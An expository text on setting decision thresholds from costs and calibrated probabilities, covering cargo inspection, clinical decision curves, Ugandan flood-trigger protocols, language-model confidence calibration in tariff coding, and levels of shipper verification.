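Suppose the carrier has inspectors for only 2,000 containers. If they open flagged containers in order of arrival, they will find about 278 bad ones, and the total cost will be $15.4 million. If they start with the highest scores, they will open all 1,000 bookings at 45% and 1,000 of those at 10%. They will find about 462 bad containers, and the total cost will be $11.8 million.

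The shortage has in effect raised the threshold from 2.5% to 10%. One more inspection at the 10% level would prevent about $2,000 in losses, so the carrier should pay up to that amount for it, through overtime or outside inspectors. Wynants and colleagues describe a similar effect in hospitals with long waiting lists, where a false positive also delays treatment for a patient who needs it.

Ranking by probability alone works only if every miss costs about the same. Otherwise, the inspectors should rank containers by the loss they expect to prevent per hour of work. A container with a 4% risk and $100,000 at stake should come before one with a 10% risk and $20,000 at stake, if both take equally long to open.

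Even with spare capacity, inspecting bookings below the 5,750 flagged ones would lose money, because the next inspection costs $500 and prevents only about $220 in losses. But if the inspectors are on salary and would otherwise be idle, the real cost of one more inspection might be below $220, which would make it worthwhile.

### Three bands instead of two

The carrier can add a cheaper step between releasing a container and opening it. Suppose a clerk can ask the shipper for photographs and a safety data sheet at a cost of $50. The answers raise concern about 80% of bad bookings and 10% of good ones, and inspectors open the containers that raise concern. The average cost of this check for a booking with probability *p* is

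$$50 + 500\,[0.8p + 0.1(1-p)] + 20{,}000 \times 0.2p = 100 + 4{,}350p$$

The expected cost of a clerk's check covers the clerk's time, the inspections that follow and the losses from bad bookings that the clerk clears. Releasing the container has an expected cost of 20,000*p*, and opening it costs 500. Releasing is therefore cheapest when *p* is below about 0.64%, the clerk's check is cheapest between about 0.64% and 9.2%, and opening is cheapest above that.

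| Band | Score | Bookings | Bad bookings | Bad bookings missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Below 0.64% | 84,250 | 90 | 90 | $1.80 million |
| Check with the shipper | 0.64% to 9.2% | 12,000 | 270 | 54 | $2.37 million |
| Hold and open | Above 9.2% | 3,750 | 640 | 0 | $1.88 million |
| Total | | 100,000 | 1,000 | 144 | $6.05 million |

The carrier saves about $0.8 million compared with using a single threshold, misses 144 bad containers instead of 200, and opens about 600 fewer containers overall. This works only if the clerk finds information that the model did not have.

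The limits of the bands depend on whose losses are used to set them. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* derives green, yellow, amber and red warnings from two tables of losses, one for a typical user and one for the forecaster. The user's losses give a red warning for the top three of eight categories of forecast severity. With the same forecasts, the forecaster's losses never give a red warning, because the forecaster loses more from a false alarm and severe forecasts are very uncertain. A buyer should therefore ask whose losses determined the colours on a supplier's screen.

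### A further check before an irreversible step

An inspector can close a container again, but some actions are hard to undo. Suppose the carrier is thinking of dropping a shipper whose booking scores 45%. In the reliability table, 36% of such bookings were bad. Dropping the shipper costs $10,000 in lost business and, if the shipper is dishonest, prevents $40,000 in later losses. The threshold is 25%, so dropping the shipper pays:

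$$0.36 \times 40{,}000 - 10{,}000 = 4{,}400$$

But the carrier could open the container for $500 first and drop the shipper only if the goods are there. If the contents settle whether the shipper is dishonest, the average gain is

$$0.36 \times (40{,}000 - 10{,}000) - 500 = 10{,}300$$

The inspection more than doubles the gain because it avoids dropping the 64% of such shippers who are honest. It would be worth doing at any price up to $6,400, but only because its result could change the decision.

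*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* shows why such a check matters. Its model predicts deaths among neurological intensive-care patients, but in the external test, nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high-risk survived to discharge. The paper warns against using the high-risk threshold to limit or withdraw treatment, although the same flag might be a good reason for a doctor to take another look.

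Waiting can serve as another check, since forecasts usually improve as an event gets closer. *Critical Decision-Making Issues in Disaster Relief Supply Management* describes a model by Lodree and Taskin for firms that expect a surge in demand if a storm becomes a hurricane. The firms update the storm's probability with each new forecast and choose when to order emergency stock. A carrier has a firmer deadline, because opening a container becomes much harder after the ship has sailed.

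### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit measures how much a model helps at a given threshold *t*. With *N* cases in all, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The last factor converts false alarms into the same unit as correct flags. A threshold of 5% means that a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unneeded treatment, as Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) explain in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. At the carrier's 2.5%, the ratio is 39 to 1, so its net benefit is

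$$0.008 - \frac{0.0495}{39} \approx 0.0067$$

Over 100,000 bookings, that is worth as much as finding 673 bad containers with no false alarms. Each find has a benefit of $19,500, so the carrier saves $13.1 million by inspecting flagged bookings instead of none.

A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds and compares the model with acting on every case and with acting on none, which always has a net benefit of zero. The table gives points on the carrier's curve, with net benefit measured in bad containers per 100,000 bookings.

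| Threshold | Loss per miss that implies it | Use the model | Inspect all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $100,000 | 835 | 503 |
| 2.5% | $20,000 | 673 | −1,538 |
| 7% | About $7,100 | 406 | −6,452 |
| 20% | $2,500 | 200 | −23,750 |
| 50% | $1,000 | 0 | −98,000 |

The model beats both simple policies at every threshold in the table except 50%, where it flags nothing. At the 7% threshold, the calibration error in the 5% group reduced the carrier's net benefit. Because 8% of bookings in that group were bad, flagging them would have raised the net benefit from 406 to 427.

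Decision curves can show that a model with respectable statistics is useless. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, describe a comparison of two models for deciding which men with a raised blood marker need a prostate biopsy. One had an AUC of 0.67 with some miscalibration, and the other had an AUC of 0.61. Neither was better than performing a biopsy on every man unless the risk threshold was above 30%, and few men would require a 30% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy.

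Vickers and colleagues also argue against choosing a model only if its advantage is statistically significant. They give the example of a traveller who must choose between two buses, one that has been on time 70% of the time and another 67%. The traveller should take the first, however uncertain the difference. In their example of a useful biopsy model, even a study of 250,000 patients would probably fail to show a significant benefit at a 5% threshold. A carrier that has to choose between two suppliers today should pick the one with the higher net benefit, after subtracting any cost of switching. Uncertainty is a reason to collect more outcomes, especially if the existing data don't rule out a large loss.

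### Comparing models when the costs are uncertain

Comparing models by net benefit at one threshold can lead people to choose the wrong model if the threshold is wrong. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* that machine-learning researchers routinely ignore this problem. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify the evaluation measures used in 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two conferences that did not specialise in health, where more than half the papers used it. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score. These counts depend on how accurately the language model identified the measures, but a few errors would not explain such a strong pattern.

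Flores and colleagues prove that the best threshold for a calibrated model is *C/L*, and that ranking models by accuracy is equivalent to assuming that *C/L* is one half. When the number of inspections is fixed, a suitable measure is how many bad cases are among the top-scoring ones. The AUC averages over different numbers of inspections, so it does not describe performance at any particular number.

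The ordinary Brier score has a different weakness. It averages the cost of wrong decisions over all thresholds from 0% to 100% with equal weight. For the carrier, 95% of that range is above 5%, and those thresholds would make sense only if a miss cost less than $10,000. Flores and colleagues propose averaging over a plausible range instead. If the carrier is confident that a miss costs between $10,000 and $50,000, it would compare models over thresholds from 1% to 5%. It would raise every score below 1% to 1%, lower every score above 5% to 5%, and calculate the Brier score from the results. To get the average cost of wrong decisions, it would subtract the score that perfect predictions would receive after the same adjustment, then divide by the width of the range.

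A test of weather forecasts shows how much the choice of task can matter. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), Raeth and Ludwig compared a conventional physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. Each produced 50 forecasts per day for 2021, up to 15 days ahead. The two models performed similarly on standard measures of temperature forecasts. The researchers then simulated European growers deciding whether to protect crops from frost, varying the danger temperature and the costs of protecting crops needlessly and of failing to protect them.

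Decisions based on the machine-learning forecasts cost up to 15% less for hardy crops at 15 days ahead, but up to 11% more for crops that suffer damage at milder temperatures. In a similar test on heatwaves, the model cut costs by up to 9% at 10 days ahead. It made little difference to costs for wind-power sales.

Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions because they could not find real ones, and the percentages are the largest differences across many settings. They also checked each model against a different weather record, which could account for part of the gap. Still, one model was better for some growers and worse for others, even though the two had scored almost the same on the standard measures. A carrier should therefore compare suppliers at its own threshold, with its own costs.

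### Thresholds for miscalibrated scores

The cost-loss rule assumes that events scored at 2.5% happen 2.5% of the time. A carrier with enough recorded outcomes can recalibrate the scores, but a new user may know only that they could be wrong by a few percentage points. For this situation, Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, work out which threshold minimizes worst-case regret, the difference between the result of the chosen threshold and that of the best threshold in hindsight.

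Let *t* be the cost-loss threshold and α the largest error that any score might have. For low thresholds, their answer is:

- If α is smaller than *t*, keep the threshold at *t*.
- If α is between *t* and 2*t*, lower it to 2*t* − α.
- If α is more than 2*t*, act on every case.

The threshold falls because a miss costs much more than a false alarm when *t* is low. For thresholds close to 100%, it rises instead. If the carrier's scores could be wrong by one point, it would keep its threshold at 2.5%. If they could be wrong by up to three points, it would lower the threshold to 2%, and if they could be wrong by more than five, it would open every container.

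The last result shows the danger of planning for the worst case. The carrier's largest known error is nine points, so it would spend $50 million instead of $6.9 million under this rule, even though that error is in the 45% group, which it inspects anyway. A second version of the rule uses the average error, which is only 0.17 points for this carrier, so the threshold would stay at 2.5%.

Rothblum and Yona found the same difference in data on 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. Thresholds based on the largest error often made decisions worse, while those based on the average error helped slightly. The adjustment helped more when the model had little training data or was tested separately on patients who had been short of oxygen, for whom the model was poorly calibrated. When the model had plenty of training data, assuming a large error made decisions worse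 overall.

### Sending supplies before a flood

Humanitarian agencies make the same kind of decision when a forecast shows that a flood is likely but not certain. Relief goods are cheaper to move before roads become impassable, but if the flood never comes, the agency has spent money it could have used elsewhere. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez et al., 2014) cites a review which found that only about 12% of disaster-related funding over twenty years went to reducing risk beforehand.

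Forecast-based programmes deal with this by agreeing on the trigger, the funding and the actions in advance. According to the German Red Cross, managers who follow the agreed procedure face no blame if the disaster does not happen. The programmes reserve expensive or disruptive steps, such as evacuation, for high probabilities and take simpler steps at lower ones, much as the carrier does with its bands.

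The best-documented early case is the Uganda Red Cross Society's choice of a flood trigger in north-eastern Uganda, described in *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016). In workshops, disaster managers discussed the costs of acting successfully, failing to act and acting in vain. For each action, they then estimated how many times out of ten they would accept acting in vain. They settled on about five for digging drainage trenches, moving food to high ground, and handing out water containers, soap and chlorine tablets. They dropped evacuation because about a quarter of them would not accept a single evacuation in vain.

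The forecasts came from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which is a physics-based river model, not a machine-learning one. It runs 51 forecasts a day with slightly different weather, and the probability of a flood is the share of those forecasts that reach a danger level. The researchers counted an action as successful if a flood came while the supplies were still useful. Chlorine tablets were useful for 30 days, so sending them still counted as a success if the flood came five days late.

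They had only 2,014 days of forecasts to compare with the one local river gauge. To account for chance, they resampled this record 10,000 times and counted the samples in which more than half of a trigger's activations were false alarms. This happened in 24% of samples with a trigger of 30%, 19% with a trigger of 50% and 18% with a trigger of 70%. Raising the trigger made little difference because the record contained so few floods.

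The managers would accept acting in vain half the time. That limit covers all actions together, while the trigger applies to the least certain of them. If the forecasts were calibrated, a 50% trigger would start some actions at 50% and others at 90%, so fewer than half would be in vain. The programme could therefore set the trigger below 50% and stay within the limit. Similarly, about 14% of the carrier's flags are correct, but it should open any container with a risk above 2.5%. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues add that people often say "50%" when they are unsure, so the limit itself may be a poor guide to what the managers wanted.

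The Red Cross first acted on the forecasts in November 2015. *Ugandan early flood warning system triggers pre-disaster humanitarian action* (2015) reports that the area flooded after heavy rain, as predicted, but one success is weak evidence that the trigger was right.

The Uganda Red Cross Society (2021) set the trigger in its flood protocol at a 70% probability, in the districts most at risk, of a flood of a size that occurs about once in five years. The flood also had to affect more than 1,000 households, and no more than half of the alarms could be false. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC, 2023) reported that a false alarm later led the Society and its partners to recheck the trigger. When a forecast set off the protocol on 15 November 2023, IFRC gave the required probability as 60%.

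The Uganda Red Cross Society's *Early Action Protocol Activation* (2023) budgeted 348,761 Swiss francs to help 2,383 households, or about 146 francs each. By the cost-loss rule, a trigger of 60% is right if the help prevents about 244 francs of loss per household when a flood comes. If it prevents much more, for example by stopping a cholera outbreak, the trigger should be lower. Soap and water containers also remain useful without a flood, which reduces the real cost of acting in vain and also favors a lower trigger.

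Agencies may also choose a lower trigger than the one that minimizes cost, in order to catch more disasters. *Seasonal forecasts offer economic benefit for hydrological decision making in semi-arid regions* compares the two aims for extreme wet conditions in the Chira basin, with a *C/L* of 0.36. A trigger of about 60% minimized cost, but one of about 35% was better for catching most of the events. With calibrated forecasts, the trigger that minimized cost would have been close to 36%, so the 60% figure suggests that the forecasts overstated the risk.

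### Catastrophic losses and fixed limits

The cost-loss rule uses average losses, so it doesn't account for the risk that one large loss bankrupts the company. The carrier's 200 missed containers cost a total of $4 million on average. If each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a $100 million fire, the carrier will usually lose nothing, but it has about a 4% chance of at least one such fire. A single fire would bankrupt a carrier with $60 million in capital and no insurance.

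Opening the 10,000 bookings that score 1% would cut that chance to about 1.8%. Under the cost-loss rule, this isn't worthwhile because it costs $5 million and prevents $2.2 million in average losses. An owner could reasonably accept the cost to reduce the risk of bankruptcy. The owner can still apply the rule by counting bankruptcy as a loss on top of the ship and cargo. The extra inspections are then worthwhile if avoiding one fire is worth more than about $227 million.

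Low probabilities are harder to check. Suppose a miss could kill crew members, and the carrier puts the average cost of a miss at $10 million. The threshold then falls to 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. Inspectors would have to open about 320,000 containers with that risk to find 16 bad ones, so the carrier can't tell whether a score of 0.003% is accurate or the true risk is ten times as high. Under Rothblum and Yona's worst-case rule, no score is low enough to justify releasing a container if the possible error is more than twice the threshold.

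This is the best argument for fixed limits, such as a rule that no container from an unverified shipper may travel next to the crew's quarters. The rule doesn't depend on a probability that nobody can measure or on a price for a sailor's life. An auditor can check whether the crew followed it. When a ship is late, a manager under pressure can also find a reason to halve the estimated loss more easily than a reason to break the rule.

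But a fixed limit also causes losses, even if nobody calculates them. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* argues that a memorable round number in a medical guideline helps doctors act consistently but exposes patients to extra risk if the best threshold is elsewhere. Because the Ugandan managers refused to evacuate anyone in vain, the programme would not fund an evacuation even before a nearly certain flood.

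A limit works best when it restricts what is exposed to the danger, as separate stowage does, rather than requiring a score that no model can support. The carrier can then use the cost-loss rule for the remaining decisions and calculate what any stricter limit would cost. For example, opening the 84,250 bookings with the lowest scores would cost $42.1 million and prevent 90 misses, or about $2.3 billion for each fire avoided.

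## Confidence reported by language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now read invoices, suggest tariff codes and answer messages from carriers, and they often give a confidence score with their output. CustomsCity's *CustomsAI HTS Classification*, a sales page for a tariff-code tool, promises an "accuracy percentage" that shows how confident the AI is in each suggestion. The software produces this figure before anyone has checked the answer, so it is not a measure of accuracy.

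A supplier can get a confidence score from a language model by asking the model for one, by reading the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. The buyer needs to know which method the supplier uses, because each fails in different cases.

### Asking the model

Users can prompt a model to add a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that its answer is right. This stated confidence works with any model and adds only a few words to the output. The drawback is that the model generates the number as text, just as it generates the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a 2026 position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. The numbers also tend to be round. In a test from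 *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), four of the eleven models gave a round number every time.

Sometimes the model gives no usable number and the software fills one in. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) treats a missing confidence score as 50%. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a clerk who sees 50% will take it for the model's assessment of the document.

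### Reading the word probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Reading these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but many commercial suppliers don't provide them.

A token's probability is the chance that the model writes it given the text so far, not the chance that the claim is true. If a model is equally likely to write "truck tyres" or "lorry tyres", each wording gets 50%, even though both make the same claim. A model asked whether a carrier is insured may give "yes" 97% because similar questions in its training text usually had that answer, even if it hasn't seen any insurance record. Longer answers also tend to have lower combined probabilities. Twenty words with a probability of 95% each have a combined probability of only 36%, so some tools take an average instead.

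A high average probability across tokens can hide one uncertain token that makes the whole answer wrong. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*. The Harmonized System (HS) is the international list of six-digit codes for traded goods, and the first two digits of a code give the chapter. For "DOWSIL(TM) PMX-1507 FLUID", a silicone product, their model predicted 382499 instead of 391000. The second digit had a probability of 50%, and each of the others had at least 97%. The later digits had high probabilities because they fitted the wrong chapter. The six probabilities average about 90%, but their product, which is the probability of the whole code, is 47%.

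The same problem affects models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Once the reasoning ends with "so the code is 382499", the model will almost certainly repeat that code, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### Sampling several answers

Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If eight of ten answers give the same tariff code, the agreement is 80%. Ten answers cost roughly ten times as much to generate as one, and someone has to decide which answers count as the same.

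Agreement between repeated answers measures how stable an answer is, which only sometimes helps to reveal an error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the lead author's birthday, so low agreement would have shown that it was guessing. Asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 every time. The right answer is 1, so at least five of the ten answers gave the same wrong number.

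Sampling more answers doesn't always give a better confidence estimate than the model's stated confidence. In a comparison from *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the 10% of answers with the highest stated confidence were right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the 10% with the highest agreement among ten samples.

### Recent tests of stated confidence

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from a law-school entrance exam, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. Their confidence varied less than their accuracy. A freight office that used a model's stated confidence to decide which documents to check could check too many routine documents and too few difficult ones.

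In one of the sets, LifeEval, a model uses a person's sex and an age they have already reached to guess the age at which they will die. It then states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables, so the results don't depend on disputed answers. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Average true chance | Calibration error (percentage points) |
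|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 2.5 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 18.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 26.7 |

The models guessed about equally well, but they differed in how closely their stated confidence matched their accuracy. The three best calibrated are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The five reasoning models in the study had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15 for the other six. When a guess had to be within one year, however, the models' average stated confidence was 34%, while the true chance of being right was under 10%.

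*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place could answer. It used the Brier score, for which lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103. Another Gemini 3.1 model, Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Picking answers at random and always stating 25% confidence would score about 0.188, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

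A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, and the volunteer got only 70.5% right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had always stated their own average accuracy as their confidence, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's actual score was half that, while Gemini's was only 28% lower, so the volunteer was probably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One volunteer is too few to conclude that people in general are better at this.

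Stated confidence can still help with ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved geometry problems that it rated at least 50% likely to be within its reach. They dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the rest. Its scores ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUC of 0.714.

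### Tasks with many steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, such as reading a booking, looking up the shipper and filing a form. Its confidence in one step can differ from its confidence in the whole task. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of going right, all ten go right only about 60% of the time. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* therefore defines the confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed. It may also be unclear whether a single step was right, because several options are often acceptable.

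Measured this way, agents are badly overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) used 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. After each attempt, a second agent estimated the chance that it had succeeded. The average estimate was 73% for GPT, compared with an actual success rate of 35%. It was 77% compared with 22% for Gemini, and 61% compared with 27% for Claude. Gemini's estimates before the work began averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks.

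*Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar gap on long tasks. Halfway through, agents stated 77% confidence on average, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65%. The calibration error was 46 points halfway and 34 at the end, equal each time to the gap between average confidence and success rate. The two are equal only when no confidence group has a success rate noticeably above its stated confidence, so the agents were overconfident across the scale. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concluded from its tests that agents' confidence can help rank tasks but needs recalibration before anyone uses it as a probability.

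### How training distorts confidence

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues explain why this tends to produce calibrated word probabilities. If the model gives a group of continuations too much probability, scaling that probability down improves its training score, so training tends to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after this first stage and worse calibration after further training by reinforcement learning.

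That further training often uses human preferences. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model can therefore get higher ratings by sounding confident, even if its answers are not correct more often.

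Early results on stated confidence were mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite two 2022 studies in which models expressed calibrated confidence when suitably prompted, and a 2023 study that found models were often overconfident, though less so as they became more capable. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study where the stated confidence of models trained on human preferences was more reliable than their word probabilities.

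Newer comparisons favour word probabilities over stated percentages, at least for ranking answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated percentages. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports 0.63 to 0.75 against 0.53 to 0.60. The older and newer results can both be right, because a score can rank answers well while its percentages are wrong. The first comparison covers only models that don't reason before answering, so it may not apply to those that do.

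Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at most. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right then gains from answering only if

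$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > t$$

With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. This penalty is the same ratio that net benefit uses to weigh false alarms.

The argument explains why a model guesses, but not why it would claim 95% confidence in a guess. A test that grades only the answer ignores the stated confidence, so a model could guess every time and still accurately report its confidence as 30%. The preference for confident answers better explains inflated percentages. Grading also can't easily explain why models are underconfident on easy questions, or why developers who compete on the same tests produce models with such different Brier scores. The paper offers a proof and a survey of tests, but no experiment that retrains a model under the new scoring. The proposal is still sensible for a company that tests models itself, because the company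 can set the penalty based on its own costs.

### Tariff codes in Busan and Shanghai

Choosing a tariff code is hard for a language model because there are more than 5,000 six-digit codes and cargo descriptions are often short and vague. Kim and colleagues used 23,355 descriptions of import containers from the Port of Busan in South Korea. Their best model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, assigned the expected six-digit code 71.6% of the time after training on such descriptions, compared with 21.8% without that training.

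The software blocks any digit that can't lead to a valid code. If only one digit is valid at some position, the model gives it a probability of 100%, whatever the cargo is. Even so, the model's probabilities separated right codes from wrong ones fairly well. The table groups codes by the model's probability at each level and shows how often the full code was right.

| Model's probability | Grouped by chapter | Grouped by heading | Grouped by subheading |
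|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| 95–99% | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| 90–95% | 77% | 74% | 77% |
| Below 50% | 36% | 25% | 37% |

The order of the reported percentages is useful, but the percentages don't match the chance that the code is right. When the reported probability at the subheading level was 95–99%, the code was right only 80% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then shortened codes wherever the probability fell below a cut-off. For a container described only as "PIRELLI BRAND TYRES", for example, the software would keep the heading for tyres and drop the subheading, which depends on the type of vehicle.

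| Cut-off | Codes shortened | Wrong endings removed | Right endings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,362 | 869 | 1,413 |
| 80% | 1,859 | 814 | 929 |
| 70% | 1,437 | 707 | 600 |
| 60% | 1,017 | 508 | 360 |
| 40% | 244 | 130 | 46 |

A cut-off of 60% gives the largest surplus of wrong endings removed over right endings lost. At least 81% of the codes it left whole were right. But it is the best choice only if leaving in a wrong ending costs the same as removing a right one. If a wrong ending costs five times as much as having a clerk restore a right one, 80% is the best cut-off in the table.

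A serious weakness of all these figures is that "right" means only that the smaller model agreed with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The terminal had no official codes, so the researchers used codes that Gemini had generated from the same descriptions. Gemini inferred from the brand that the Pirelli tyres were for passenger cars, and the smaller model may have been correct to give its own choice a low probability. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that practical use requires tests against codes from customs.

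*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), by Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, some of them from Chinese customs, tested a system against codes chosen by people. The system applies the tariff's legal rules in fixed stages. On *HSCodeComp* (2025), a test built from 632 online product listings, it matched the published six-digit code for 64.2% of products. It attaches a confidence level to each suggestion, but the study doesn't report whether suggestions with higher confidence were more accurate.

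The study does show that agreement between two models is weak evidence that their answer is correct. A smaller model from the same Qwen family, run through the same stages, gave the same code as the larger model for 489 of the 632 products. The larger model matched the published code for only 406, so at least 83 of the shared answers were wrong by that standard.

The published codes are open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues had a language model and then a customs expert review the 226 mismatches. The expert sided with the system in 96 cases and with the published code in 34, judged 83 open to professional disagreement, and found faulty data in 13. Zhang and colleagues report a corrected accuracy of 85.8%, counting the 96 and the 13 as correct, but those counts give 81.5%. They did not review the 406 matches, where the system and the published code could both be wrong. In two of the five published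 examples of system errors, the stated reason supports the system's code. A company that tests a model's confidence should therefore first settle who decides which code is correct.

### Replacing stated confidence with observed accuracy

A company can log the confidence a language model states with each answer, check a sample of those answers, and build a reliability table showing how often answers in each confidence range were correct. It can then use the observed accuracy for each range in place of the stated confidence.

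Suppose the hypothetical carrier uses a language model to suggest tariff codes. The carrier picks 2,000 suggestions at random, and a customs broker determines the right code for each without seeing the model's confidence.

| Stated confidence | Codes checked | Right | Observed accuracy | Two standard errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 400 | 376 | 94% | 2.4 |
| 95–98% | 600 | 480 | 80% | 3.3 |
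| 85–94% | 600 | 420 | 70% | 3.7 |
| 70–84% | 300 | 150 | 50% | 5.8 |
| Below 70% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 9.8 |

The next time the model reports 97% confidence, the carrier uses the observed accuracy of 80% instead. If a check costs $30 and a wrong code costs $300, checking saves money when the chance of error is above 10%, the cost-loss threshold. A reported confidence of 97% implies a 3% chance of error, so a carrier that trusted the figure would skip the check. For the 600 codes in that group, it would save $18,000 on checks and lose $36,000 on 120 wrong codes. Based on observed accuracy, the carrier should skip the check only when the model reports 99% or 100%.

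If accuracy is about the same in every confidence group, stated confidence doesn't help tell right codes from wrong ones, and the carrier should use the overall accuracy for every code. It can build the same table from word probabilities or from agreement between answers, and keep the method that best separates right codes from wrong ones for the price. Answers without a usable confidence number need their own row in the table.

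The log should also record the task, the exact prompt and the version of the model. A table built on tariff codes doesn't apply to invoice totals. If the supplier replaces the model, a reported confidence of 97% may correspond to a different accuracy, and the carrier has to check a new sample before it relies on the table again.

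## What an automated pass leaves unproven

A pass means only that a case passed one particular check. Many systems show the same green tick for a correctly formatted number and for a confirmed shipper, so anyone relying on a pass needs to know which check produced it.

### Five levels of validation

Suppose a trucking company emails a freight broker and offers to carry a load. The broker can check five things, but each check leaves something unproven.

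| What a check can establish | How the broker might check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The format is right | The registration number has the right number of digits | No company has that number |
| The record exists | The federal register lists the number as active | The insurance certificate in the email is a forgery |
| The document is genuine | The insurer confirms that it issued the certificate | The sender copied it from the real company |
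| The presenter is the owner | The broker calls the company on a number from an independent source and asks about the offer | The cargo differs from its papers |
| The goods match | Someone compares the cargo with the papers at loading | Someone diverts or swaps the cargo later |

The first level proves little, as the check on container numbers shows. Under the ISO 6346 standard, each number has four letters, six digits and a final check digit. Software converts the letters to numbers, multiplies the ten values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, adds the results and divides by 11. The remainder is the check digit, with 10 written as 0. For CSQU305438, the sum is 6,185 and the remainder is 3, so the full number is CSQU3054383. This check catches most typing errors, but anyone can calculate a correct digit for a container that doesn't exist, and a random last digit is right one time in ten.

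Checks at the first three levels stop a thief who invents a company or forges its papers, but not one who uses a real company's details, because he passes them as easily as the company would. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 offers come from such impostors, and the checks reject 5% of honest carriers, for example because a certificate has expired. About 945 honest offers and all 5 from impostors get through, so the share from impostors rises slightly, from 0.50% to 0.53%.

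### Real credentials in the wrong hands

In a fictitious pickup, a thief poses as a carrier, collects a load and disappears with it. He might start by copying the registration number and insurance certificate of a trucking company with a clean record. He then writes to a broker from an email address that differs from the company's by one letter. The broker's software finds an active registration, valid insurance and a good safety score, all of which belong to the real company. The broker sends the pickup number, a driver gives it at the warehouse, and the staff load his truck. The real company may first hear of the job when the broker asks where the freight is.

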